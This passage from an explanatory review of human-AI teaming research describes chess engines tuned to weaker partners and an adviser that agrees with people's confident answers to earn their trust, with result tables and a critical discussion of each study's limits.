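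The engines also did worse when their partner was stronger than the one they were designed for. With a stronger version of Maia, the Attuned engine's score in Hand and Brain fell from 55% to 37.5%, and Tree's score in the tag-team game fell from 56.5% to 41.5%. Engines designed for the stronger partner still beat Leela when they played with the weaker one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that engines built for weak players take more risks to exploit mistakes, which hurts them when the other players don't make those mistakes. If so, a designer who isn't sure how skilled the human players are should probably assume that they are fairly skilled.

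The weak players' style mattered as well as their skill. The Expector and Attuned engines scored only 44% in the tag-team game when the weak players' moves came from a very different program about as strong as Maia. The Expector did better with models of 23 individual human players, even though it used a generic Maia to predict their moves. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23 models.

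No people took part in these games. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a test of a similar idea with human players, who each played on from 30 positions. They began ten games with their own move, ten with a move by the very strong engine Stockfish, and ten with a "Valuemax" move, chosen to suit how the human was likely to play afterwards. The researchers picked positions where simulations predicted a clear advantage for Valuemax, so the test can't show how much such moves would help in ordinary positions.

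In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players teamed up with Maia and chose before every turn whether to name the piece or make the move. Many said naming the piece gave them more control, so an engine that always names the piece might win more games while taking over the part of the job that people value. But all 21 played with the same version of Maia, so the study can't show whether people do better with an accommodating partner than with a stronger one.

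### Agreeing with people to earn their trust

An adviser also faces the risk that the person will ignore its recommendations. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) proves that even rare departures from an algorithm's recommendations can lead to arbitrarily bad results. A plan that is excellent when followed completely may be disastrous if the person skips one step.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* looks at how an adviser can lose a person's trust. In its model, people who feel sure of an answer keep it, whatever the AI says. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability that depends on how often it agrees with them when they feel sure:

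chance of following the AI when unsure = 1 − share of confident answers that the AI disagrees with

Suppose a person identifying animals in photos gets 40% right when unsure. One adviser gets 80% of these difficult photos right but disagrees with half of the person's confident answers. The person follows its advice on half of the difficult photos, so they get (0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 40), or 60%, of them right. Another adviser gets only 70% of the difficult photos right but disagrees with just a tenth of the confident answers. The person follows its advice on 90% of the difficult photos and gets 67% of them right. The second adviser is less accurate on the difficult photos but more useful because the person follows its advice more often.

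The researchers therefore trained two specialist models. One learned to predict what people would say when they felt sure, and the other learned to give correct answers when people were unsure. For each new photo, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't have to measure how sure the person is.

The test of this idea used photos of everyday objects, which people find easy, and dog breeds, which people find hard. The table shows each adviser's accuracy alone and with a simulated person, who was right 65.1% of the time without help.

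| Adviser | Alone | With the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Specialist in agreeing | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Specialist in correcting | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| System that switches between the specialists | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The reported gain of up to 9% is the rise from 69.1% to 75.1%, or 6 percentage points. Each specialist is poor overall because it is good at only one kind of photo, but the system that combines them is much more accurate than the standard model, so this isn't really an example of a weaker AI making a better partner. The combined system would also do better without the person, who lowers its accuracy by over 7 points.

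The better examples are the specialist in correcting and the single model trained for the team's result. Both were less accurate alone than the standard model but slightly more useful to the team, by 0.8 and 1.8 points respectively.

The researchers also derive a minimum for how much switching reduces errors compared with the best single model, in a simplified version of the problem:

gain ≥ ½ × (2α − 1) × μ × p(1 − p) × D²

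Here α is how often people are right when they feel sure, and p is the share of cases where they feel sure. D measures how different the two specialists are, and μ measures how quickly a model's errors grow as its settings move away from the best ones. The guaranteed gain disappears if people's confident answers are no better than coin tosses, if people are always sure or never sure, or if one model could do both jobs. The gain falls by almost two thirds if people feel sure in 90% of cases instead of half.

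All of the team results come from simulations. The researchers based the simulated person's mistakes and confidence on 4,644 answers that real people gave about 500 images, but nobody received advice from these models. The single model and the switching system were designed around the same rule for when people follow advice that the simulation used, so the test favours them if the rule is wrong. Real people might trust an AI more after seeing that it was right to disagree. The researchers also stopped training the models early to leave room for the human to contribute, and a fully trained standard model would probably have been a stronger competitor.

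Agreement has a drawback that overall accuracy may not show. When a person is confidently wrong, the model that specializes in agreeing has learned to repeat the mistake. This makes no difference to the simulated person, who ignores advice when sure, but a real person might have listened to a warning.

### Matching the weakness to the problem

All of these methods, including taking low-value targets, make sense only if the team's result matters more than the AI's own. They differ in what the AI gives up and what its designer needs to know.

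| | What the AI gives up | What it is meant to prevent | What the designer needs to know about people | Tested with people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking low-value targets | Points for itself | Both partners chasing the same target | Which targets they will go for and catch | Yes |
| Choosing at random | The best colour for its own position | A deadlock | Where they get stuck and how much noise they can cope with | Yes |
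| Playing moves that are easy to follow | The strongest move | A position the partner can't handle | What moves they are likely to make | Yes, for Valuemax moves, but not for Hamade and colleagues' engines |
| Agreeing when people feel sure | Accuracy on some questions | The person ignoring good advice | When they feel sure and what makes them trust advice | No, only with simulated people |

The random bots need the least information during a game because they look only at their neighbours' colours, but Shirado and Christakis had to find the right amount of noise and the right positions for them. The Bottom-Feeder needs more, because it relies on a rough guess that people will take the valuable targets. The chess engines need the most. They use a detailed model of their partner's moves and can do worse than Leela when that model is wrong.

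Some of these methods could also work in the target game. An AI that occasionally tried a different target might discover that its partner was ready to take the one it passed up. An AI that planned for its partner's next move might take a target worth 7 on the far side of the circle and leave one worth 6 near the human, so that someone slow to choose can still reach a target. Agreeing with the human would help only if the AI suggested targets, as the planner did in Karny and colleagues' single-player game, because the AI's own catches don't need the human's approval.

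Deliberately weaker play doesn't help a team that lacks the problem it is meant to prevent. Random choices slow down a group that wasn't stuck, and a cautious chess move wastes an opportunity if the partner would have found the follow-up to a stronger one. The Bottom-Feeder's weaker play has the same drawback with 15 targets on screen, because the two players seldom want the same one.
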